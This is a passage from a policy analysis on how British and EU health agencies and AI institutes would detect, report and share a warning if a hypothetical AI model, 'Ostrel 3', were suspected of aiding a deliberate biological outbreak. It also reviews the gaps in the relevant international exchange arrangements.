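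UKHSA also should not ask for records after every strange outbreak. Suppose that one unusual cluster in 1,000 is deliberate, and that the arrival of Ostrel 3 doubles that to two in 1,000. The other 998 would still have another cause. A warning about a model is therefore a good reason to improve preparations, but very weak evidence that any single outbreak is deliberate. Signs of genetic engineering would be a better reason to request records.

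The forensics consortium has draft guidance on raising an alert, which could be extended to include a contact at AISI and another in the police. The UK government expects the consortium to hold a tabletop exercise by July 2027 on the deliberate release of a biological hazard. Adding a suspect who had used a chatbot to the scenario would test the links with AISI and the police with little extra work.

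In the EU, national health authorities would investigate the outbreak and ECDC would assess the risk to other countries. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) sets out the Union's plan for health crises, a "toolbox" for crisis managers that covers natural, accidental and intentional threats. Its list of abbreviations includes the EU agencies for medicines, food safety, chemicals and drugs but not the AI Office, which is only weak evidence that the planners overlooked AI. The Commission intended to test the plan in a first simulation exercise in 2026.

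ECDC could ask the Commission for help, and the AI Office could ask Ostrel what its monitoring had found. But the office's powers are for enforcing the AI Act and may not cover a named suspect's conversations, which would be a matter for national police.

Ostrel might have relevant information before any doctor did. Anthropic, for example, found its five cases of worrying biological work among its own users. If Ostrel had reason to suspect its model had contributed to the outbreak, it would have to report a serious incident to the AI Office. That report might contain what ECDC needed, but no published rule covers passing it on to them. In Britain, Ostrel would have no specific legal duty to tell AISI or UKHSA about its model's involvement.

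### Exchange across borders

Institutions could pass on part of a warning through several international arrangements, but the published descriptions do not show that any of these brings AI testers together with health agencies.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they exchange | Are both AI testers and health agencies involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US partnership | The two countries' AI institutes | Joint tests, research, access to models and staff | No health agency named |
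| International network of AI institutes | Institutes and offices from nine countries and the EU | Methods for testing models | No health agency named |
| 2025 UK–EU summit commitments | British government and European Commission | Information on health, biological and chemical security | No AI tester named |
| UK–EU technical exchange on engineering biology | Participants not named | Approaches to biological security, including DNA screening | Not public |
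| G7 working group on bioweapons | G7 governments | Work on modern threats and advances in technology | Not public |

The finding about Ostrel 3 would probably travel abroad fastest through the UK–US partnership. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists joint testing, shared access to models and staff transfers. AISI's American partner is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and both institutes have tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. But the partnership did not prevent the White House's request in September 2026, so AISI cannot rely on it for access. Britain's newer agreement with Australia also links AI institutes, and ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026) emphasises cyberattacks.

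The wider network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) described its members as "technical organisations". According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The European Commission is a member, so AISI and the AI Office already have a place to meet.

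The network concentrates on methods. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a July meeting in Seoul that coincided with the network's first guide for outside evaluators. The guide covers how to choose tests, get the best performance out of a model and make results comparable. A shared way of measuring uplift could speed up a warning, because the AI Office would have less need to repeat AISI's work. Canada's institute has argued for being as open as possible about methods while withholding sensitive CBRN data. That rule is sensible for publications, but governments would need a separate, confidential channel for an urgent finding about a particular model.

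Britain and the EU have made only loose commitments on health security. At the 2025 summit they agreed to "explore the potential" for cooperation on detecting, preparing for and responding to health threats. They also agreed that biological and chemical security should be part of regular exchanges at all levels. More than a year later, the UK government was still describing its work on information exchange with the EU as exploratory. The UK government's *Security and Defence Partnership between the European Union and the United Kingdom* provides for talks every six months between the EU's foreign policy chief and the British foreign and defence secretaries. These talks could cover AI and biological weapons, but the next round might come after Ostrel 3's release in three weeks.

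The technical exchange on engineering biology comes closest to the subject. It was meant to strengthen and align the two sides' approaches to biological security, and Britain wants more international work on the combination of AI and biology. The next exchange should include AISI, the AI Office, UKHSA and ECDC. They could spend an afternoon on a case like Ostrel 3, with each participant explaining whom they would call and what they would be allowed to say.
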